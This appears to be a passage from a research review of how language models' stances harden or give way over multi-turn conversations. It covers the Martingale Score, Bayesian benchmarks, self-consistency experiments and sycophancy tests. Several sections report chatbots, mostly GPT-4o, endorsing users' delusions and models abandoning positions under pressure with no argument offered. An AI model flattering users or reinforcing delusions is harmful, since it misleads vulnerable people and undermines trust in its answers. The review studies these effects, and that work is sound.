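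The link between predictable updates and worse forecasts is the best evidence that the Martingale Score picks up something harmful, but it is limited. He and colleagues used the score's absolute value, which treats predictable hardening and predictable retreat alike. They call the link causal in one place, but it is a correlation between setups that also differ in model and prompt, though it persists when they control for those differences. They didn't demonstrate the link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so a model can harden and still become slightly more accurate by reasoning.

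### Noise makes entrenchment look smaller

Random errors in the first reading bias both the directed mean shift and the Martingale Score towards retreat. This bias affects the directed mean shift mainly when stances start near the midpoint, but it affects the Martingale Score wherever they start.

To see how large the effect is, let V be the variance of the true starting beliefs, C their covariance with the true updates, and σ² the variance of the error in each reading. The first error enters the starting belief with a plus sign and the update with a minus sign, so it subtracts σ² from the covariance. It also adds σ² to the variance. With many questions, the score approaches

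(C − σ²) / (V + σ²)

For a Bayesian, C is zero and the score is −σ² / (V + σ²), which is negative. In the four-question example, where V is 0.10, a standard error of 0.1 per reading would give a perfect Bayesian a score of −0.09 and lower model A's score from +0.6 to about +0.45.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive this bias and correct it with an extra reading. They predict the update from the belief one step earlier, which has its own separate error:

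M̃ = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

To test the correction, they simulated a Bayesian agent 300 times and added noise to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have made a rational agent look irrational. The corrected slope was +0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero. A before-and-after experiment has no earlier step to use as the predictor, but a second reading of the initial stance can take its place. The correction assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful if a judge scores all the steps at once.

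He and colleagues don't correct for this bias, but noise of this kind would have lowered their scores, so it can't explain why so many are positive. It might explain some of the negative scores in the forecasting debates, but none of those scores was significant.

### Models that move too much

Akke and colleagues tested whether models keep relying on their prior knowledge when they run experiments. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, laboratory problems such as choosing which amino acids to place in a protein. The models picked a batch of candidates, saw the measured results and picked again. A judge read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best candidate.

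After the noise correction, the slopes were negative at every step, which means the models overreacted to new data in these tasks. Their beliefs swung about three times as far after the first results as they did later. The pattern held even when the prompt disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle, so it didn't depend on prior knowledge of chemistry.

A second measure, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose, gave the same result. For a yes-or-no claim with probability p, uncertainty is 2p(1 − p) and movement is twice the square of the change in belief. In the earlier example, a belief of 0.6 moves up or down by 0.3, so movement is 0.18. Uncertainty falls from 0.48 to an average of 0.30, which is also a drop of 0.18. The two are equal on average for any Bayesian. Movement greater than the drop in uncertainty indicates overreaction, which Akke and colleagues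 found throughout.

Entrenchment produces the opposite imbalance, in which the drop in uncertainty exceeds the movement. A belief that rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9 loses 0.30 of uncertainty with only 0.06 of movement. This may happen to one belief by chance, but if it happens to most of a model's beliefs, the model is becoming certain without the setbacks that real evidence would bring.

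Akke and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because models harden when they reason without data and overreact when they are given data. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the studies also used different models and different kinds of question, which may account for some of the difference. A conversation about free buses falls between the two cases, since the user brings arguments and perhaps a few facts, but rarely measurements.

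### When the score misleads

If a model hardens on moral questions, as model A does, and retreats on scientific ones, as model B does, the two patterns can cancel in a single slope, as they do in an average. Fitting a separate slope for each topic solves this but leaves fewer questions per slope. Related questions also don't count as independent evidence about the model. If several forecasts depend on the same election, for example, one piece of news may move them all.

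A harder problem is that the Martingale property concerns the change in belief that the reasoner expects, while the experimenter measures the average change that occurs. These agree only if the starting beliefs are *calibrated*, so that claims rated at 0.6 are true 60 per cent of the time. For example, an underconfident model might give 0.6 to claims of which 80 per cent are true, and 0.4 to claims of which 20 per cent are true. If decisive evidence then arrives, the average belief rises by 0.2 in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second. The slope is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, a very high score, even though the model handled the evidence perfectly and its only mistake was to start out too unsure. The Brier results suggest that underconfidence isn't the main explanation for hardening in forecasting, because hardening that came from good evidence should have gone with better accuracy.

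The property also holds only for probabilities, and many stance scales measure something else. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a scale that stretches out near certainty. On this scale, the belief that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3 starts at 0.41 and ends at 2.20 or −0.85, which averages 0.67, so the same Bayesian seems to harden. A scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" may also be stretched near its ends, or compressed there, and nobody knows by how much. A small positive slope on such a scale is therefore weak evidence of error.

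Calling a hardened position an error is hardest to justify on value questions. Nothing will ever show whether cities *should* make buses free, and two people who agree on every fact may still disagree because one cares more about pedestrians and the other about public finances. There may be no shared evidence to update on. If a stance of 80 expresses confidence, the argument against predictable updates still partly applies, since a model that expects reflection to make it surer could be surer now. If it expresses strength of support, the argument doesn't obviously apply. He et al. found their most consistent entrenchment under chain of thought on these value questions.

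### Comparing updates with the right answer

All these difficulties come from judging a model's beliefs only against each other. A model can pass that test and still be wrong. Suppose the evidence warrants a belief of 0.6, which should then move to 0.7 or 0.5 with equal probability, but the model starts at 0.7 and moves to 0.9 or 0.5. It passes because its average belief after the move is still 0.7, yet its beliefs are always twice as far from 0.5 as they should be.

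*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks for which the correct posterior can be calculated. In the simplest, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip after each one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after t flips with h heads is (1 + h) / (2 + t). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or about 0.73.

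They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Most moved their estimates in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models' positions were harder than the evidence justified, but this wasn't entrenchment, because they followed the coin rather than a prior opinion. A Martingale Score for the first update would be useless here, since models that know nothing about the coin have little reason to start from different beliefs.

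The number of flips per message also mattered. For Qwen 3B, the average distance from the correct probability was 0.26 with one flip per message and 0.15 with the same flips grouped ten per message. Some of what looks like poor reasoning in a long exchange may come from how the evidence is split across messages.

In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings by one user, estimated which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the gap fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some gap was inevitable because the correct probabilities were calculated from the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the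 models saw only the averages. Still, the two gaps moved in opposite directions, so testing one belief may reveal little about another that should follow from it.

Social conflicts have no posterior to calculate, so Samanta and colleagues checked for consistency instead. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and revealed each story piece by piece. The model either read the pieces or replied along the way as a simulated user told it the same story. Taking part in the conversation made models less likely to blame the user, especially early on. The larger models partly corrected this as more facts came out, but the smaller ones tended not to. This kind of test suits value questions because it requires only that a model reach the same verdict from the same facts, whoever presents them.

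All seven models are now old, and Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) are more optimistic about newer ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, they conclude that current models with suitable tools could already carry out complex belief updates in scientific work. However, the length of the interaction may matter more than the model's age. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' belief updates in games with computed Bayesian updates. It found that the two matched reasonably well in early rounds, but the match got worse as the games went on and the models' updates became smaller.

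## Why would a model push its own position further with each turn?

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. When a model writes its eighth message about free buses, only the text in its context window has changed since its first. If its stance has risen from 60 to 80 and the rise isn't chance, something in that text caused it. The text contains the model's first answer, its arguments for free buses, the user's replies and, in some experiments, an instruction to defend a side. Researchers have proposed each of these as a cause of hardening.

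To show that a suspected cause of hardening matters, an experimenter has to change it and keep the rest of the text the same. Observing that the two occur together is weaker evidence, because a third factor may produce both.

### Earlier answers as evidence

A model may treat its own earlier answer as evidence that the answer is right. This counts the same knowledge twice, since the answer came from what the model already knew. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If it then treats that answer as new evidence from a source that is right 60 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the probability rises to 0.69. Doing this a second time raises it to 0.77 and a third time to 0.84, although nobody has added any information. If this explanation is right, hiding the earlier answers from the model should remove the hardening, and adding more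 of them should increase it.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what happens when a model can't see its earlier answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and recorded its answer and confidence. They then asked again, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

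Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 per cent when it was visible. The trials with blank advice are the most informative because the advice gave Gemma no new information. In those trials, Gemma's confidence matched that of an ideal Bayesian almost exactly when the answer was hidden, but was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

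Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The first showed that Gemma wasn't just copying the visible answer. In an easy task with even and odd numbers, it changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when the experimenters showed its real answer, and 74.5 per cent when they replaced that answer with a wrong one. The second showed that the visible answer didn't influence Gemma only because text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. The effect was about as large as before when the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

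Even when Gemma could see its earlier answer, it still switched 39.2 per cent of the time if the advice disagreed. After allowing for the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's confidence fell about twice as far as Bayes' rule warranted. They suggest that preference training may cause this overreaction. Criticism from a user therefore lowers a model's confidence in its position, while seeing its own earlier answers raises it.

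These experiments repeated the same question. *Written Once, Read Differently* tests whether an answer also affects how a model answers a different question. It covers 120 subjects, such as chess, with six yes/no questions about each. Every test conversation contains one question, an inserted answer of yes or no, and a second question about the same subject. The "yes" and "no" versions differ by a single token, so any difference in the model's answer to the second question must come from the inserted answer. The test used 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In 21 of the models, swapping the inserted answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the other, a very small Qwen model, it changed by 71 points.

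The study also traced this effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. Much of the direction from the point for "no" to the point for "yes" is shared across topics. The experimenter removed this shared direction by fixing each point's position along it at an average value, in the layers where information from the answer passes to later tokens. This left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random direction typically left nearly all of it.

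Even the most careful version of the removal reversed many answers to questions asked on their own, 34 per cent in one Qwen model and 40 per cent in another. The direction therefore carries some of a model's general tendency to say yes, as well as the influence of its earlier answer.

This is strong evidence that earlier answers affect later ones, but not that they harden a model's position. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, a first "yes" made a second "yes" *less* likely for most pairs of questions. Some of these effects make sense, since calling chess a sport is a reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But when the prompt for one Qwen model described an assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which a first "yes" made a second more likely rose from 12 to 81 per cent. The questions were the same, so their meaning can't explain the difference.

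The effect also shows little sign of continuing to grow with more answers, since the drift Kim and colleagues found faded after about five. A visible answer may therefore give an early boost rather than the steady climb from 0.6 to 0.84 in the calculation.

### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Seeing its own earlier answer might raise a model's confidence because the answer looks like evidence, or because the model tends to stay consistent with itself. An experimenter can separate these explanations by attributing the same answer to another model of similar ability. The answer is then evidence at least as strong as before, and arguably stronger because it is a second opinion. So the rise in confidence should persist if the model treats the answer as evidence, and disappear if the model is only staying consistent with itself.

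Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told it that the answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when it could see this answer and 31.3 per cent when it couldn't, a difference that was not significant. This supports the self-consistency explanation and counts against simple double-counting.

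Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tried a similar control with eight models and 78 moral dilemmas. They showed each model a position it had not chosen and presented it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o preferred this position to its real answer in 91 per cent of trials when the position was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. Much of this effect came from the word "your". Removing it cut GPT-4o's rate from 80.6 to 13.3 per cent on a subset of the dilemmas.

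The effect was much weaker in newer models. For GPT-5.4, the difference between an answer presented as its own and one presented as another AI's was 5 percentage points. The largest difference among the five newer models was 27 points, compared with 74 for GPT-4o. Since Kumaran and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, their result may overstate how strongly current models favour their own answers. The newer models in Wang and Koch's sample were mostly also more capable, so it's unclear whether age or capability explains the decline.

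A model's own words can also move it away from its position. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer, and either left the source unnamed or said the model had produced the argument in an earlier session. When told the argument was their own, all seven models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. So models give extra weight to their own words, whichever side those words support. In the bus conversation, most of the model's words support free buses, which would harden its stance. If the model had started by conceding several points to the user, the same tendency could have softened its stance.

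### One-sided arguments

By its eighth message, the model in the bus conversation has written many arguments for free buses and few against, and it rereads them all before each reply. They may persuade it, as they might persuade anyone who read only one side of a debate. If so, the model should keep hardening its position even if an experimenter hides its ratings or attributes its arguments to someone else, because the arguments themselves stay the same. It should harden less if it also writes arguments for the other side.

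Using prompts to change what a model writes has had mixed results. In He et al.'s experiments, a prompt to argue only for the existing belief raised the Martingale Score for forecasting but lowered it for paper review. A critical-thinking prompt made little difference.

Wang and Koch tested what happens when a model only reads arguments. They asked it to judge a moral dilemma, showed it arguments from three copies of itself with assigned positions, and asked again. If supporting arguments add up, the model should give its first answer the highest probability when all three copies support it. Two of the less capable models fit this pattern. For Phi-4, the probability of the first answer rose by 0.25 with three supporters and 0.18 with two, but fell by 0.09 with one and 0.36 with none.

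GPT-4o, by contrast, hardened more when most of the arguments were against it. The probability of its first answer rose by 0.27 with one supporter and two opponents, but by 0.13 with three supporters. Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini also became most confident when one copy supported them and two opposed them, so the amount of supporting text can't explain the pattern in these models. Perhaps a weak objection makes the first answer look better, or perhaps disagreement itself prompts a defence, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

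Neither study directly tests the full sequence, where a model writes one-sided arguments, reads them back and hardens its position. Researchers could test this directly by taking conversations where the model's position has already hardened, replacing its arguments with balanced ones of the same length, and asking for its position again.

### An assigned side

An instruction to defend one side may raise a model's confidence in that side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech it privately bet a number from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet was 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. It rose to 77.7 per cent after the rebuttals and 83.3 per cent after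 the final speeches.

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must average 50 per cent, however unequal the debaters are. An average bet of 83.3 is therefore 33.3 points too high. This reasoning doesn't depend on a judge's verdict, which helps because the AI judges often disagreed. Each model writes its latest speech before seeing the opponent's, so the two may have different information. Well-calibrated bets must still average 50 per cent across many debates, because half of all debaters lose. In 61.7 per cent of these debates, both sides ended with bets above 75.

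Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. The average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. In another version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent. The average bet then started at 50.0 but still rose to 57.1. Most of the rise came with the rebuttal, after each model had read its opponent's opening speech and written a response.

These results show that confidence rises during debates, but not that having an assigned side causes the rise, because every debater had one and there was no comparison group. The models also bet on whether they would win, which is different from taking a stance on the motion. A lawyer can grow more hopeful about a case without growing surer that the client is innocent. The models had instructions to think of the bets as amounts of money, so some may have treated them as stakes rather than probabilities. In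 the climate debates, where Siahkamari and colleagues measured stances directly, the debaters with an assigned side moved away from it.

When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could, the average bet rose by 3.1 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with 11.1 points in ordinary self-debates. That suggests the rise depends partly on which arguments a model considers before it bets. But the instruction may also have signalled that the experimenters wanted lower bets. The average bet also rose by less, 6.7 points, when they told the models that their opponent was highly skilled, which gave the models no new arguments about the motion.

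To isolate the effect of having an assigned side, an experimenter could show the same transcript to a third copy of the model that has no side, and ask it separately for each side's chance of winning after each round. If its two estimates add up to 100 while the debaters' bets keep rising, the debaters' confidence would have to come from having a side or from having written the speeches, rather than from the transcript alone. To distinguish between these two causes, the experimenter could tell another neutral copy that it had written one side's speeches.

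### Influence between user and model

In a real conversation, the user also changes. If a model makes a user more convinced, the user's next message may make the model more convinced. If this feedback occurs, each party's messages should depend on what the other said earlier. If the model only follows the user, the user's messages should not depend on the model's in this way.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this feedback in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Among the participants whose chatbot was known, most had mainly used GPT-4o. A language model labelled each of the 390,447 messages in the logs by whether the message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot sentient. The model labelled 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users' as endorsing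 one.

The team then fitted a statistical model with four kinds of influence. Each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades exponentially. For a chatbot's message, the formula is roughly

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁ · (influence of the user's past messages) + β₂ · (influence of the chatbot's past messages)

where α is the chatbot's baseline tendency. A similar formula describes the user's messages. The half-life in the table is the number of turns by the influenced party after which half the effect remains. The average contribution shows how much each influence added to the log-odds across all the relevant messages.

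| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot at first, but its estimated effect falls from 5.68 to about 0.06 after three chatbot turns. The effect of a delusional message from the chatbot itself starts lower, at 1.25, but is still about 0.56 after three turns. Because the effects of successive messages add up, the chatbot's influence on itself is the largest on average. On this scale, a contribution of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion.

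The statistical model also fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user, which supports the idea of feedback. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own past messages sustains delusions more than its agreement with the user does.

This evidence is correlational, however. Mehta and colleagues point out that predicting later messages from earlier ones can't rule out a hidden common cause. The topic could easily be one. If a user keeps asking about a supposed discovery without endorsing it, the chatbot may keep endorsing it because the questions keep coming, but this would appear in the statistical model as an effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages.

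The labels may also exaggerate the pattern, because the labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so the labels of neighbouring messages partly depend on the same text. The participants had experienced severe delusional episodes and donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

It would be unethical to induce delusions in people to test this, but an experimenter could test the chatbot's influence on itself without new participants. They could replay the logs to a chatbot, replace some of its earlier endorsements with neutral replies, and see whether its next message still endorses the delusion. The user's later messages would no longer fit the conversation perfectly, so the replay should stop soon after each replacement.

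### Sticking with a failing decision

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. Models might do the same if they stick to positions merely because they have taken them. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic human experiment to test OpenAI's o4-mini. Acting as a finance executive, the model gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

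In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. By contrast, after bad results the model gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself (an average of $4.65 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). When the model advised an executive who wanted to keep funding the failing division, it never supported the plan.

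Other setups gave very different results. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 99.2 per cent of cases when two copies of the model decided together as equals, and in 46.2 per cent when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures may be unreliable, because the published averages are inconsistent. The paper gives one division's average share of the money as 0.992 with equals and 0.462 with an adviser, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Those two shares imply an overall average of about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487.

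In the last setup, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, and it gave that division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce, a child's university fees and the risk of losing the job. Funding the division might be in the executive's financial interest, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of past commitment. The model also hadn't made any earlier decision in the conversation and was only acting out the history in the prompt.

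Only the comparison with the predecessor varies whether the model made the first decision itself, and it shows no escalation. It covers a single model, which had clear figures showing that its choice had failed. The result fits Akke and colleagues' finding that models overreact to experimental data. Self-consistency may matter more when a user offers arguments instead of results, as in the bus conversation.

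### Editing a finished conversation

An earlier turn can affect a model only through the text, so an experimenter can test each of these causes by changing one part of an existing transcript and asking the model for its final stance again.

| Change to the transcript | Hardening should shrink if the cause is |
|---|---|
| Remove the model's stated positions but keep its arguments | Its earlier answers |
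| Attribute the model's messages to someone else | Consistency with itself |
| Replace the model's arguments with balanced ones | One-sided arguments |
| Remove the instruction to defend a side | The assigned side |
| Replace the user's messages with neutral ones | The user's influence |

Kumaran and colleagues made the first two changes for short factual answers, so the evidence that a model favours its own visible answer is causal, at least for the models they tested. The evidence on one-sided arguments comes from experiments that also changed other things, and the debates had no control condition in which the model had no side to argue. In the Stanford logs, researchers inferred the influence between user and chatbot from correlation.

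Changing the attribution is harder in a long conversation because the chat format marks which messages the model wrote, and a sentence attributing them to someone else would contradict that format. A cleaner test would paste the whole transcript into a single user message, describe it to one copy of the model as its own earlier conversation and to another as a conversation between strangers, and ask both for their stance on free buses.

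## Do models harden or give way in conversation?

Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its answers to more than half of their questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. By contrast, in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4.1 discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and those playing supporters became firmer in their support.

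Both results can be right, because the experiments differ. The partner may be a person, a scripted user or another model, and may or may not try to change the model's mind. The model may defend its own view or one the experimenters assigned. The exchange may last one message or 20 rounds. Some measures of how a model's position changes also can't detect hardening.

### Partners who argue for the other side

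The persuasion test by Geng and colleagues comes closest to the bus conversation, because the partner argues against the model's own answer. Four models answered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about possibly unsafe requests. A model from another family then argued for the opposite answer for ten rounds, using one of five techniques, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. In a separate debate condition, the two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other.

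Geng and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers without a conversation partner. Six models answered 51 political survey questions, read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and answered again. In a fourth condition, the models looked up material on the web themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
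|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Each question had two possible answers, so a changed answer is always a move to the other side. A model that became surer of its first answer would count as unchanged, so these percentages can't show hardening. Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, which can show hardening. They count movement away from the initial side as positive, so their measure is the directed mean shift with its sign reversed.

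Every model moved away from its initial side on average, in debate and under all five techniques. The average movement ranged from 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 35.6 for GPT-5. This is good evidence that models soften when another model argues against them, though some individual answers may have hardened.

The choice of questions probably made it easier for the models to give way. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused, so there was usually a case for both answers. Claude's steadiness may also depend less on argument than it seems. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety requests outright, which tended to persuade its partner that the requests were harmful.

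The models changed their answers less after reading texts than after talking with a partner, and some of the changes cancelled each other out. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its answers, but the net shift was 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and 1.4 after progressive ones. The particular facts in the texts may not have mattered much, because the shifts didn't consistently shrink when the experimenters blanked out the sentences most relevant to a survey question.

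The web research column also suggests that GPT-5 does not often change its political answers merely because someone asks twice, since it changed only 1.7 per cent of them after research.

### A person as the partner

GPT-4o gave way to people as well. *Beyond One-Way Influence* recruited 266 people and analysed the conversations of 166 who talked to GPT-4o about one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o was assigned the side opposite each person's. Each person talked for at least ten minutes and sent at least five messages.

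In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between the two stances narrowed mainly because GPT-4o moved. In 36, it narrowed mainly because the person moved, and in 8 the two moved equally. In another 8, one party moved so far that they swapped sides, and in 25 the gap stayed the same or grew. The paper reports that GPT-4o did most of the moving in 62 per cent of conversations with the standard chatbot and 64 per cent with the personalised one, but these figures leave out the conversations in which the gap didn't narrow. Across all 166, the figure is 54 per cent.

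However, this design left GPT-4o almost no room to harden its position. On average, the person and the model started about 3.5 points apart on a scale where the largest possible gap is 4, so GPT-4o started at most about half a point from its end of the scale. The researchers also assumed that GPT-4o started with the stance it was told to take, instead of measuring it. If the model never fully adopted that stance, it would appear to have retreated from it.

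GPT-4o was assigned the side it defended, so moving towards the person could have been a return to its usual position rather than a concession. An experimenter could check this by asking GPT-4o for its position on each topic before assigning it a side, and then comparing the conversations in which the two matched with those in which they didn't.

According to the paper's abstract, personal stories are the most likely to trigger a change in stance. The paper's figures for GPT-4o don't support this. A classifier found a change after 40 per cent of the messages with a personal story, 40 per cent of those with an emotional appeal and 41 per cent of those with a logical argument.

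Participants noticed only part of GPT-4o's movement. With the standard chatbot, the measured gap narrowed by 44 per cent of the scale's length, while the gap people perceived narrowed by 29 per cent.

### Objections without arguments

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give way when the user offers no arguments, since giving way to good arguments isn't sycophancy. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, uses a scripted user and five-turn conversations. In the debate part, each model was instructed to defend a given side on 100 questions. After each answer, the user disagreed without giving a reason and asked for the model's thoughts again.

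GPT-4o judged whether each answer still took the expected position. Write yₜ = 1 if the answer at turn t does and yₜ = 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark then has two measures:

turn of flip = average over conversations of min{t : yₜ = 0}

number of flips = average over conversations of Σ 1[yₜ ≠ yₜ₋₁]

The turn of flip is the turn at which the model first fails, and the number of flips is how often it switches between holding the position and dropping it. Some published averages for the turn of flip are below 1 and the best are just under 5, so the score seems to count the turns before the model first fails, with 5 for a model that never fails. With five answers, there can be at most 4 flips.

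The other two parts of the benchmark don't assign the model a side. The user's question takes a stereotype for granted in one part and contains a false factual assumption in the other. The model should object, and the user then insists over four more messages, for example by citing personal experience. All the models in the table are versions trained as assistants.

| Model | Debate, turn of flip | Debate, number of flips | Stereotypes, turn of flip | False assumptions, turn of flip |
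|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.94 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.85 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

In debate, the larger models almost never dropped the assigned side. The smallest Qwen model dropped it almost at once and then went back and forth, averaging 2.63 flips, compared with one for a model that gives way and stays there.

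The low scores on stereotypes are harder to interpret because a model that misses the stereotype in its first answer scores 0, even though it hasn't come under pressure. GPT-4o's score of 1.23 therefore combines conversations in which it gave way with others in which it never objected.

GPT-4o held its assigned side in these debates but retreated from it in the conversations with people. This difference may be partly because the people gave reasons and the scripted user didn't, and partly because of how each study measured change. With people, GPT-4o moved by less than two points on the five-point scale, usually towards neutral rather than to the other side. SYCON Bench doesn't count a retreat from firm to mild support as a flip. It also can't detect hardening, because a model that becomes more certain gets the same score as one that repeats itself.

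Prompt wording had a large effect on small models. Prompting the smallest Qwen model to answer as a third person called Andrew raised its turn of flip in debate from 0.83 to 4.02.

Hong and colleagues conclude that training models as assistants makes them give way more, but their results support this better for small models than for large ones. They compared trained models with the raw text predictors behind them, and counted how often a model that took its assigned side in its first answer kept it in its second. After this training, the rate fell from 94 to 45 per cent for the smallest Llama model and from 71 to 15 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. It barely changed for two larger models, and rose from 89 to 100 per cent for the largest Qwen model.

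### Returning to a usual level

When experimenters assign a model a stance, it often drifts towards the view it would give without instructions. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) measured this drift in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They gave two copies of the same model starting opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), and had them discuss one of 12 statements for five rounds. The statements ranged from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. After each round, they asked each copy for its stance and calculated it from the answer probabilities, but did not keep the question in the copy's context.

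They repeated this with six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. On most topics, the two copies moved towards the same point wherever they started, and usually got close to it after the first round. Brockers and colleagues call this point an *attractor*. It often lay near the opinion the model gave when it had no assigned stance.

To separate the causes, they fitted a statistical model to the changes. Its two main terms are

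change in stance = α · e^(−t/τ₁) · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + β · e^(−t/τ₂) · (b − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the copy's own stance, xⱼ is its partner's and b is the attractor. The first term is the pull of the partner and the second is the pull of the model's usual view. Both fade as the number of rounds t grows, at rates set by τ₁ and τ₂. Two further terms cover a tendency to agree with whatever the statement says and a pull towards the first speaker's opening opinion.

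When each term was fitted alone, the pull of the usual view explained the most movement. The partner's pull tended to be at least as strong for GPT-4o-mini and Grok, but these two models also moved the least overall. Grok was the only model whose two copies didn't end up closer together.

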